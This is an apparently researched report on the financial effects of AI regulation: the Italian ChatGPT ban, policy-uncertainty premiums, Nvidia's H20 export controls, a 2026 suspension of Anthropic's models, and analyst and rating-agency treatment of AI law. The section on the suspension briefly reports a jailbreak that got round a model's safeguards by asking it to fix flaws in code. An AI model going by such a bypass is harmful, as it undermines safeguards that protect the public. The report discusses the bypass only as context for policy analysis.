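Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used the ban to test how much access to generative AI was worth to the companies that use it. They compared the share prices of Italian companies with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe. This removes price movements that affected both groups, but not those specific to Italy.

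According to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse than the matched companies during the ban. Within Italy, buying the most exposed shares and betting against the least exposed would have lost about 1.5% in three days and 5.5% over 20 trading days. Younger and smaller companies suffered more.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to explain as the cost of a four-week ban. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 3%, a company that lost a full month's cash flow would lose only about 0.6% of its value. Losing access to a chatbot for a month should cost much less than that. Investors may have feared a longer ban or strict rules on other AI tools, and some of the 8.7% may reflect other differences between Italian companies and the companies they were matched with.

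The ban may also have made it harder for investors to get information. Analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely than foreign analysts to issue a forecast for the same company, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares widened. Part of the fall in share prices may therefore have come from less research and costlier trading rather than from lower profits.

The study offers evidence of a ban's effect on AI users but not on developers, because OpenAI had no listed shares and Italy was a small part of its market. Still, the study suggests that a sudden loss of access can move share prices more than a law that gives companies years to prepare.

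### Why policy uncertainty could carry a premium

A rule can affect share prices without passing. Investors may also demand a higher return because they don't know what the government will do. Pástor and Veronesi set out the standard theory in *Uncertainty about Government Policy and Stock Prices* (2012) and *Political Uncertainty and Risk Premia* (2013).

In their models, nobody knows exactly how a policy affects companies' profits, but investors and the government learn about the current policy by watching how companies perform. A new policy's effects are less certain, so investors discount profits more heavily, and share prices can fall even if the policy is expected to raise profits. Share prices should fall on average when a government announces a policy change, because investors can usually predict the changes that help companies most and prices rise before the announcement, while the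 bigger surprises tend to be unwelcome.

Investors also don't know how much adopting each policy would hurt the government politically. They learn about this from speeches, negotiations and other political news, and share prices move as investors revise their estimates. Such news affects prices most in a weak economy, when the government is more likely to abandon its current policy. It has little effect when the current policy is almost certain to stay.

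Kris Shen's paper adapts the theory to AI. The government can switch between favourable and unfavourable AI policy, and investors don't know the political cost, c, of a restrictive one. Their uncertainty about c, measured as a variance, shrinks as news arrives:

variance at time t = 1 / (1/σ_c² + t/h²)

Here σ_c² is the initial variance, and h measures how noisy the political news is. If both σ_c² and h² equal 1, the variance falls to a half after one year and to a third after two. News therefore moves investors' beliefs most at the beginning, when they know least. Most of the price movement may be over by the time a legislature votes.

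Uncertainty alone doesn't create a premium, though. Suppose a share will be worth $110 if AI policy turns out favourable and $90 if it turns out restrictive, and each is equally likely. Ignoring interest, investors who could diversify the risk away would pay $100. Now suppose that restrictive policy would come when the whole market was doing badly, so that investors valued an extra dollar at $1.10 in that case and at only $0.90 in the favourable one. They would then pay:

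½ × (0.90 × $110) + ½ × (1.10 × $90) = $99

Investors still expect to receive $100, so their expected return is about 1%, which is the risk premium. If restrictive policy came during booms instead, the two weights would switch, investors would pay $101, and the premium would be about −1%.

### Do large AI companies earn a premium?

Kris Shen looked for this premium in US share returns from July 2009 to June 2023. With larger companies weighted more heavily, the tenth of companies with the most AI talk earned 0.96% a month more than the tenth with the least. With all companies weighted equally, the difference was −0.32% and not statistically significant. Shen interprets this to mean that large AI companies earn more because they bear more regulatory risk, while small ones earn less because investors value their growth opportunities.

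But these results don't single out regulation. Large technology companies did unusually well in those years, so the higher returns may reflect growth that investors hadn't expected rather than compensation for risk. Shen partly addresses this by estimating expected returns from option prices. These estimates were also higher for companies with more AI talk, by 0.45% to 0.73% a month. Even so, option prices can't be used to tell whether investors were worried about regulation, competition or something else.

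Shen got the opposite result with a more specific measure, which counted AI terms that appeared in the same sentence as words about regulation. In regressions that gave each company equal weight, companies with higher scores on this measure earned lower returns. Small companies dominate such regressions, so the result neither supports nor rules out a premium among large companies. A further test designed to account for risk factors that researchers may have left out found mostly insignificant premiums, which Shen attributes to the short sample of 168 months.

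Investors may instead have been reacting to AI itself. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, tracked AI use between January 2024 and April 2026 with data on 380 trillion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Shares that tended to rise when AI use grew quickly later returned about 0.6% a week more than shares that tended to fall. They also returned 1.7% more in the five days around major model releases. Even without the release weeks, the difference was about 0.34% a week.

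Borri and colleagues' measure of exposure does not include regulation. They acknowledge that the returns might be a reward for risk or might reflect investors changing their minds about which companies would benefit from AI. AI advanced so quickly during the period that no one can tell these explanations apart with confidence, and the same difficulty applies to a premium for AI regulation.

### A premium in newspaper coverage

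Yanhui Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measured AI risk from newspaper coverage rather than conference calls. Shen selected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained terms for both AI and risk. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same articles, sorted this coverage into 18 topics. Shen kept 14 and used similarity of wording to match them to the risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. This produced four daily news factors: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

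For each factor, Shen calculated how much each day's coverage differed from the level expected from the previous day's. Each month, Shen estimated every company's beta for the factor, which is how strongly its shares had moved with these differences over the preceding three months. Shen then sorted the companies into five groups by beta and compared the top and bottom groups' returns in the following month.

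Only the misinformation factor gave consistent results. Companies with the highest betas on this factor earned between 0.49% and 0.57% a month more than those with the lowest, after adjusting for standard influences on returns such as company size and profitability. This adjusted difference, called alpha, adds up to roughly 6% to 7% a year. In all 30 versions of the regressions that included all four factors, misinformation was the only factor with a positive and significant estimated premium.

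The evidence from comparing portfolios is less uniform. Before adjustment, the difference in returns was 0.429% a month, which was not significant (t = 1.52). Shen calculated 75 alphas for the misinformation factor using different methods. Only ten were significant at the 5% level, and none of those used betas estimated over a full year.

The gap in beta between the top and bottom groups also shrank to about 5% of its original size in the month after Shen formed them, so most of the apparent difference in exposure must have been noise. An investor would have to dislike AI news risk very strongly to demand an extra 6% a year for the small difference that remained.

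### Is it a premium for policy uncertainty?

The name of Shen's "misinformation" factor is misleading, because the factor is built from a single topic whose articles are mostly about elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. The topic-matching method assigned 36% of this topic to misinformation and the rest to malicious use and socioeconomic harm, so the factor is the amount of coverage of the topic multiplied by 0.36. Multiplying by a constant doesn't affect whether a premium is significant, and Shen would have obtained the same portfolios by using the topic's total coverage and calling it "AI and politics".

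The factor also peaked around policy news. Coverage surged around the development and passage of the EU AI Act, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed at the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, and developers' voluntary safety commitments. Yanhui Shen concludes that more coverage tends to mean clearer rules and less uncertainty. Companies with high betas do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it becomes more uncertain, so investors demand a higher return for holding them, which fits Pástor and Veronesi's theory.

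It also fits Shen's finding that companies with high betas tended to be expanding their assets quickly. Earlier research found that companies invest less when policy is uncertain, so those with large investment plans might benefit most from clear rules. But this support is only indirect, because fast-growing companies are sensitive to many other kinds of news. Technology companies were also not significantly more exposed than companies in other industries. A premium found mainly among fast-growing companies in general may not apply to Alphabet or Microsoft.

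Before presenting the tests, Shen predicted that misinformation was the category most likely to carry a premium, partly because it could lead to policy changes affecting many companies, but left the mechanism and direction of the effect to be explained afterwards. The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. If companies with high betas had earned less, one could have said that AI-policy coverage surges when investors are worried, and that investors accept lower returns on shares that do well at such times.

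Coverage can also increase when the rules become less clear. Companies know more about what they must do after the European Parliament passes a law, but less after a senator proposes a new licensing regime, and the factor counts articles about both events in the same way. The peaks Shen examined were often official decisions, which would make the coverage look more reassuring than it was in an ordinary month. The tests also used daily surprises rather than the monthly peaks.

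If the factor tracked falling policy uncertainty, it should move in the opposite direction to existing measures of that uncertainty. Shen compared it with daily changes in the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which is also based on newspaper articles, and found almost no correlation (at most 0.045 in either direction). The index covers taxes, trade and much else, so AI policy could become clearer without noticeably affecting it, and the result is not decisive. Still, the most obvious independent measure doesn't support the interpretation.

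Shen matched each day's articles with share returns on the next trading day, to avoid using information that investors didn't yet have. But investors usually respond to important policy news within minutes, often before a newspaper article appears. The betas may therefore exclude the main reaction and measure only what remained of it the next day, which could explain why they were so unstable.

The premium already existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which Shen takes as evidence that the later surge in AI coverage didn't create the result. But the timing also makes AI law a less convincing explanation, because companies faced few AI-specific rules in those years and the Commission did not propose the AI Act until 2021. Investors could have been anticipating rules, but the same articles also covered elections and disputes over social media platforms, which were more immediate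 concerns for many companies.

Researchers could test the policy explanation more directly by asking readers who haven't seen the later share prices to judge whether each article made future AI rules more or less predictable. If shares that rose on news of more predictable rules and fell on news of less predictable ones later earned higher returns, the case for a premium on AI-policy uncertainty would be much stronger.

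## What did export controls cost Nvidia and Anthropic?

Most AI rules cost companies too little, or take effect too gradually, for outsiders to measure the financial effect. Two US export restrictions are exceptions because they stopped sales directly. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion and lost billions more in sales over the following months. In June 2026 the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all its customers for 19 days. Anthropic's loss is much harder to estimate but was probably small compared with the company's value.

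### The H20 charge

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with earlier US export controls. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, to other countries under US arms embargoes, or to companies based in any of them. The requirement also covered any chip that could exchange data with its memory or with other chips as fast as the H20. Officials were concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April, they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The next day, Nvidia told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025), which companies file to report important events between quarterly reports, to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

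Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion in May, less than it had expected, because it could reuse some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the next quarter, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia shares rise on strong Q1 earnings, despite export control headwinds*.

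Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing inventory and that the H20 had no market outside China. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia nevertheless sold some of the chips outside China in the next quarter, which brought it a $180 million benefit.

Adding the charge to the lost sales would count the same chips twice. If Nvidia had sold $10.5 billion of H20s that cost $4.5 billion to make, it would have earned $6 billion. Without the sales, it lost the $4.5 billion, so it was $10.5 billion worse off rather than $15 billion. Even $10.5 billion is probably too high, because Nvidia would have had to spend more to finish some of those chips, and it could use the spare factory capacity for other products.

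### What investors thought the Chinese market was worth

Nvidia's shares dropped almost 7% in after-hours trading when the company disclosed the restriction, according to Fortune (2025). They had closed at about $112, so the drop took roughly $190 billion off the company's value, about 35 times the expected charge.

Lost future sales can explain most of the drop in Nvidia's market value. At $8 billion a quarter, those sales come to $32 billion a year. If Nvidia kept half of this as profit, the profit grew by 3% a year, and the discount rate was 10%, the Chinese H20 business would be worth about $230 billion. The drop was therefore about what one would expect if investors thought most of that business was permanently lost, though they may also have been allowing for further controls.

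The after-hours price is better evidence than daily prices because it moved soon after the filing and before the next day's news. On 9 April, the day the government privately informed Nvidia of the controls, its shares rose by about 19% because President Trump had paused many of his new tariffs. On 16 April, the first full trading day after the filing, they closed 6.9% lower, but the S&P 500 also fell by 2.2%. With a beta of 2, that leaves an abnormal return of about −2.5%, too small to be statistically significant in a month of such large swings.

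By 28 May the shares were trading just under $140 (Fortune, 2025), a quarter more than before the announcement. Morningstar's analyst raised the estimate of Nvidia's value because, in the words of the full headline of *Nvidia Earnings* (2025), "Export Controls Aren’t Slowing It Down". Demand from the rest of the world had outweighed the loss of China, but Nvidia would presumably have been worth more with sales to China as well.

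### The government relented, but few customers came back

The government began granting H20 licences in July 2025. In August it announced that Nvidia could sell to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds, but by the end of the month it had not published a regulation setting out this requirement. A few customers received licences, but Nvidia sold no H20s to China that quarter. By late October it had made only about $50 million from licensed sales, according to a summary of its quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2025).

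Kress said during the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the large orders Nvidia had hoped for never came. By then the Chinese government had publicly questioned the chip's security, and Chinese competitors had had months to win over Nvidia's customers. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, this time in return for 25% of the proceeds.

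Sales to China have since recovered a little. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products, the family that includes the H20 and the H200, to China in the quarter to October 2026. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites the figure from Nvidia's financial commentary. The shipments were equal to about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The H20 alone had supplied 10% of revenue in the quarter when the licence rule began, even though Nvidia could not sell it to China for the last two and a half weeks of that quarter.

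If China had still supplied a tenth of revenue in the latest quarter, Nvidia would have sold about $10 billion more there than it did. This is only a rough estimate of the continuing loss, because Nvidia may not have had that many chips to spare and some Chinese customers would have switched to Huawei's chips anyway. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

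The US tightened its export controls again on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department filed a rule that requires licences for certain advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. In some cases the rule also requires a licence when an overseas data centre rents substantial computing power to companies based in restricted countries, including China. Tao and Chi report that the next day Nvidia announced a standing committee on national security and export controls.

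Researchers will struggle to separate the new rule's effect on Nvidia's share price from the effects of other news. Nvidia published its quarterly results a day later, and that same month its founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive and then got the job back (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*).

### Why Anthropic switched off its models for everyone

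Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. US export law can apply within the country because it treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as a "deemed export".

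The order took effect immediately, and The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign users. An American bank that used Fable, for example, might employ people of thirty nationalities, and Anthropic would have had to identify each of them that evening. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers and left its older models running. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality.

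The letter gave no details of the government's concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. This one essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found the jailbreak and taken it to the White House. Amazon also sells competing models, so some analysts doubted that security was its only motive.

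Anthropic said that Fable had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives largely agreed in a signed letter. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the jailbreak and that the issue was "easily resolved".

Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026).

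### What the suspension could have cost

Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales when it announced the suspension, but its total revenue allows a rough estimate. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $185 million a day, which comes to $3.5 billion over 19 days. If the two models would have brought in a fifth of that, the suspension put $700 million of revenue at risk.

Many customers could use an older model in the meantime. Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, and Opus, the next model down, costs $25. If customers moved 80% of their work to Opus, Anthropic would have kept $280 million of the $700 million and lost about $420 million. The real loss could easily be half or double that, because the share of sales and the share of work that moved are both guesses. June revenue was probably lower than the third-quarter average, and Anthropic lost no revenue from subscribers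 on fixed monthly fees unless they cancelled. Even a $1 billion loss would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's value at the price investors paid in November.

Anthropic was also lucky with the timing. Its customers had used the new models for only three days, so few could have built anything important on them. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This made it harder for unhappy Anthropic customers to switch to a stronger competitor.

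Some costs may outlast the suspension, such as the loss of foreign customers who switch to local suppliers. The stricter safeguards may also block legitimate work, since Anthropic had already acknowledged complaints that Fable's filters were too broad.

Some of Anthropic's losses in the same months came from the earlier dispute over military use, not export controls. The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, a process it began after that dispute.

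### Did the order lower Anthropic's valuation?

Anthropic had no public share price in June, so the immediate reaction came from commentators, who mostly worried about its plan to list. Semafor wrote that it is hard to take a company worth nearly $1 trillion public when one of its key products isn't on the market. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. He predicted a quick settlement followed by another dispute six weeks later.

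FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated Anthropic's future value shortly before the order and again afterwards. The table shows its forecasts from *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). The pessimistic case is the value FutureSearch thought Anthropic had a 10% chance of falling below.

| Forecast | Before the order | 18 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
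| Market value 90 days after listing, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, pessimistic case | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Latest likely listing date | May 2027 | April 2028 | During 2027 |

The median rose during the suspension because SpaceX had listed at a high price, which made investors likely to pay more for large AI companies. The order mainly affected the pessimistic case, which fell by $123 billion and regained about three-quarters of that when the government relented. FutureSearch thought the remaining loss would persist because investors had learned that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product.

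This sensibly explains how a short suspension could matter more than the lost sales, but the valuations are one forecaster's judgements, and nobody traded at them. The size of the drop depends on how likely FutureSearch thought a long standoff was, and the standoff was short.

The prices investors paid are a poor measure of what the order cost Anthropic. The company was worth nearly $1 trillion when the order arrived. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83 each, above the range it had proposed, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The order did not prevent a successful listing, but it may have lowered the price. If the company would have been worth $1.55 trillion without the order, the $50 billion difference would be impossible to separate from the effects of five months of revenue growth, new models and changing enthusiasm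 for AI shares.

Run-rate revenue has the same problem. A company that takes in $4 billion a month and grows by 10% a month reaches about $5.3 billion a month after three months. If a suspension permanently costs it 3% of its sales, it reaches about $5.2 billion, still 29% more than it started with. Without a suspension, growth of 9% a month would produce almost exactly the same revenue, and nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted its growth to within a percentage point.

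Run rates can exaggerate a loss as well as hide one. A run rate multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, so a one-off loss of $200 million in June would reduce that month's run rate by $2.4 billion. Comparing Anthropic's daily sales in June with those of a developer the government did not restrict would give a much better estimate of the loss, but developers don't publish daily sales.

### How these orders differ from safety laws

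In both cases officials restricted particular products and told the company privately. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, without consulting the public or publishing the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not released the June order. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual rules on court review of government agencies. Companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but they can't count on a judge to overturn it quickly.

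The frontier AI laws of California and New York give companies much more warning. California's governor signed SB 53 about three months before it took effect, and New York's law has given developers about a year. Each law imposes the same duties on every large developer, and neither lets officials take a model off the market because they think it is unsafe. Companies can also lobby legislators for months while a bill is pending. Anthropic could only negotiate after the fact, by sending senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend.

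A statute can still give officials wide discretion. The EU AI Act, for example, lets the Commission request a recall. Whether officials can stop sales matters more to investors than the age of the law that lets them do it.

The cost also depends on how long sales stop. Nvidia lost access to its Chinese customers for months, and more than a year after licences became available, most of that business had not returned. Anthropic restored its models within three weeks, and its listing went ahead in November.

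### Do the losses say anything about transparency and testing laws?

The losses from export controls are almost no guide to what transparency laws would cost. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion because of a ban on sales, whereas a developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents while it goes on selling its models. Nvidia's loss is therefore a poor reason to oppose California's law, which requires developers to write reports.

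Testing laws are a closer comparison, since a developer waiting for test results also loses weeks of sales. A scheduled test should still cost less per day than Anthropic's suspension did, because the developer can plan for a 30-day test and doesn't have to withdraw a product that customers already use. That doesn't hold if the law lets officials extend the test indefinitely or block the release, because the developer could then lose the whole market for the model, much as Nvidia lost most of the Chinese market.

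A well-designed testing law might even help developers by replacing sudden orders with a known procedure. Anthropic argued for something like this on the day of the order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, similarly complained to Roytburg about how the government was reaching its decisions, saying, "There's nothing open and public".

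The June order also suggests a limit to that argument. In the weeks before Fable's release, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after launch. The tests were voluntary, and passing them gave Anthropic no right to sell the model. A testing law would protect developers from similar orders only if Congress also limited the Commerce Department's power over models that had passed.

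## How do analysts and rating agencies treat AI law?

Analysts and rating agencies mention AI law when assessing frontier AI companies, but their valuations and ratings depend mostly on growth, profit margins and the cost of computing power. A warning about regulation changes a valuation only if the analyst's method includes a number for it.

### Four ways to include regulation

Suppose a share will be worth $100 if governments leave the company alone and $70 if they adopt a restrictive rule. An analyst who thinks the rule has a 10% chance can weight the two scenarios:

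0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $70 = $97

A second analyst agrees with all of this but describes the rule in a paragraph and leaves the target price (the price the analyst expects the share to reach) at $100. If the rule's chance of passing rises to 30%, the first analyst lowers the target to $91 and the second changes nothing. If the rule then passes, the second has to cut the target by $30 at once. Clients can dispute the 10% estimate only with the first analyst, because the second didn't publish one.

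Some analysts base their price targets on the single most likely outcome, so they have a reason to leave a target unchanged when an AI rule has only a 10% chance of passing. But their targets will be too high on average if most of the unlikely events would hurt the company.

Analysts can also raise the discount rate or lower the multiple, which is the ratio of a company's value to its revenue or profit. The table applies each method to the same share.

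| Method | Adjustment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Two scenarios | 10% chance of a 30% loss | $97 |
| Higher discount rate | 10.5% instead of 10%, with growth of 3% | $93.33 |
| Lower multiple | 19 times profit of $5 a share instead of 20 times | $95 |
| Text only | None | $100 |

Raising the discount rate by half a percentage point lowers the valuation by more than twice as much as the scenarios do. The analyst could arrive at $97 by raising the rate by only about 0.2 points, and nobody can estimate a discount rate that precisely.

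Analysts can easily lower a revenue multiple to account for regulatory risk, but the result is hard to interpret. Before Anthropic's listing, investors were applying multiples to the $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue projected for 2028, according to an article carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext (2026). At $195 billion of revenue, lowering the multiple from ten to nine reduces the company's valuation by $195 billion. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is about 7.7 times the $195 billion, but the multiple alone doesn't show whether investors had deducted anything for regulation.

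### What a $965 billion Anthropic had to achieve

PitchBook, a private-markets data company owned by Morningstar, published a note on Anthropic on 9 June 2026, three days before the government's order against Anthropic's newest models. In the note, *Anthropic*, Rolfes (2026) assumes that shareholders require a return of 12% a year and that cash flow eventually grows by 3% a year. On those assumptions, Anthropic would need free cash flow (cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment) of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion post-money valuation of its latest funding round.

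The growth formula for a company's value roughly reproduces this result. With $130 billion of cash flow in 2030, Anthropic would be worth $130 billion ÷ (0.12 − 0.03), or $1.44 trillion, at the start of that year. Discounting that sum to June 2026 at 12% a year gives about $965 billion.

Rolfes expects a mature Anthropic to keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, so it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Its run-rate revenue in June 2026 was about $50 billion. It would also need a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, and Rolfes estimated it at about 44% for the second quarter.

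| Case | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Below 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Needed for the current price | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

AI law doesn't appear in any of these cases, even as commentary. It is also missing from the five scores Rolfes gives for business quality and from the ten developments that would change the note's recommendation. The only regulator Rolfes discusses is the SEC, whose questions about Anthropic's governance could delay the listing by 60 to 90 days. The risks that Rolfes says the market hasn't priced in are a market correction, a geopolitical shock and a bad listing by SpaceX.

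Few people could have predicted the June order, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was already public. Rolfes also considered non-financial measures. One of the ten developments is a share structure that concentrates votes with the founders, which is at least as hard to value as a law.

Rolfes gives the cases no probabilities, so clients can't calculate an expected value or see how likely a restrictive law would have to be to matter. A rule that reduced cash flow by 5% from 2030 onwards would lower the $965 billion valuation by about $48 billion, far less than the $325 billion range of the base case. Raising the discount rate from 12% to 13% would lower it by about $124 billion, so an analyst who added that point "for regulation" would be assuming that AI law reduces the valuation by more than twice as much as the 5% cut would.

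Later that summer, after the government had lifted the order, Morningstar asked Rolfes about regulatory hurdles. Rolfes replied, "I don't think regulatory is a hurdle, per se", explaining that rules just set standards that Anthropic has to meet in each country (Lauricella, *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*). Rolfes considered computing power and energy the biggest hurdles. But local governments can restrict both, and Rolfes added that delayed data centres would hurt Anthropic's growth and margins.

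When asked about AI models that go rogue, Rolfes listed tighter regulation, legal liability and slower deployment as possible costs to investors. The two answers are compatible if Rolfes expects ordinary rules to be cheap and a government's response to an accident to be expensive. Rolfes didn't give a figure for either.

### Bulls and bears argue about growth

New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research, published a much harsher valuation of Anthropic in October. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) explains that the firm worked backwards from a price to the profits needed to justify it. If growth slows to 20% a year from 2028 and after-tax operating margins improve to 20% over ten years, Anthropic is worth $144 billion. In another scenario, with 36% growth, it is worth $1.1 trillion. Most estimates of the cost of an AI law would be small compared with the difference of nearly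 $1 trillion between these scenarios.

Investors had similar concerns when Anthropic published its third-quarter results. In *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* (Shao, 2026), Jay Ritter of the University of Florida said that a valuation above about $1.41 trillion would exceed 40 times the past year's revenue. Only 14 of 4,110 US listings between 1980 and 2024 had reached that multiple, and on average those 14 did worse than the market. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, questioned whether revenue could grow fast enough to cover Anthropic's computing commitments.

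In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2026) sorts the prospectus's disclosures by the part of a valuation they affect, and one heading is "Operating and Regulatory risk". This groups regulation with the uncertainty of the business rather than with its growth or profits. Damodaran also argued that investors would price the shares on measures such as run-rate revenue instead of valuing the company's future cash flows. Pricing the shares this way does not require a view on AI law.

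In *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, Weiss Ratings complained in August that people debating Anthropic's value almost never ask whether the government will let it profit. Weiss sells investment research, so it has a reason to present a risk as neglected, but its complaint fits the PitchBook note well. After the prospectus came out, analysts did tell Lim (2026) that its disclosures could attract closer regulatory scrutiny, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*.

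### Companies supply the numbers

Analysts can account for a rule much more easily when the company has already estimated its effect. Nvidia discusses export controls on its earnings calls, and its forecast leaves out data centre chip sales in China. An analyst who starts from that forecast accounts for the controls without having to predict US policy. Alphabet and Microsoft publish no such figures for AI law, so an analyst would have to make the whole estimate.

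### Rating agencies warn about AI law but act on debt

A credit rating expresses how likely a company is to pay its debts, not how much its shares are worth. If a rule took 5% off Microsoft's value, shareholders would lose around $180 billion, but lenders would still get their money back. Rating agencies therefore have good reason to ignore many rules that matter to shareholders.

S&P Global Ratings' *Your Three Minutes In AI* (March 2024) warned that the financial and reputational risk of breaking the EU AI Act could be material to creditworthiness. It cited the Act's maximum fine, 7% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a 10% profit margin, that fine would equal 70% of a year's profit. S&P stated that the article was not a rating action, so it changed no company's rating.

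S&P commented again in June 2026, when the EU was about to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. It said the delay "could create potential operational risks and unintended consequences", according to Tech Jack Solutions' *S&P Global Warns EU AI Act Delay Creates Operational Risk* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions takes this to mean that companies may put off compliance work and then have to rush it. It mentions no rating change. The postponed rules mainly concern AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, so the warning is not very relevant to frontier developers.

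In a September 2025 report, Moody's gave a 50% chance to steady AI progress until 2030 and a 10% chance to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at a broad range of intellectual tasks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Rewrite Rules of Business and Credit Markets, Moody's Says* reports that Moody's names regulatory uncertainty as one of five obstacles to business adoption, and conflicting national rules as a barrier to progress. Regulation can slow AI down in Moody's scenarios, but none of them is specifically about a restrictive law.

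The agenda of Moody's Ratings' *2026 AI Outlook* (2025) covers data centre spending, a possible bubble and geopolitics, but has no item on AI law. The agency also examined what would happen if AI companies' valuations fell by 40%, according to Bloomberg's *AI ‘Contagion Channels’ Show Huge Economic Risk If Bubble Bursts* (2026). Its sister company, Moody's Analytics (2026), gives a 25% chance to a scenario in which AI disappoints and share prices fall by about a quarter. A severe AI law is one of many things that could cause such a fall.

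S&P cut Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB− on 9 July 2026, citing the scale of its AI infrastructure spending, PPC Land (2026) reported. The new rating is one step above speculative grade, or "junk".

### Anthropic's junk rating

Anthropic's first known credit rating came from the Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller agency than Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Documents obtained by the *Financial Times* show that KBRA rated it BB+ in June 2026, one step below investment grade. The agency had figures for revenue and adjusted operating income but not for free cash flow. Its analysts filled the gap with assumptions and used a risk score instead of a full financial model, according to the Chinese-language article *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026). Without figures for a company's current cash flow, an agency can hardly estimate how a future law would change it.

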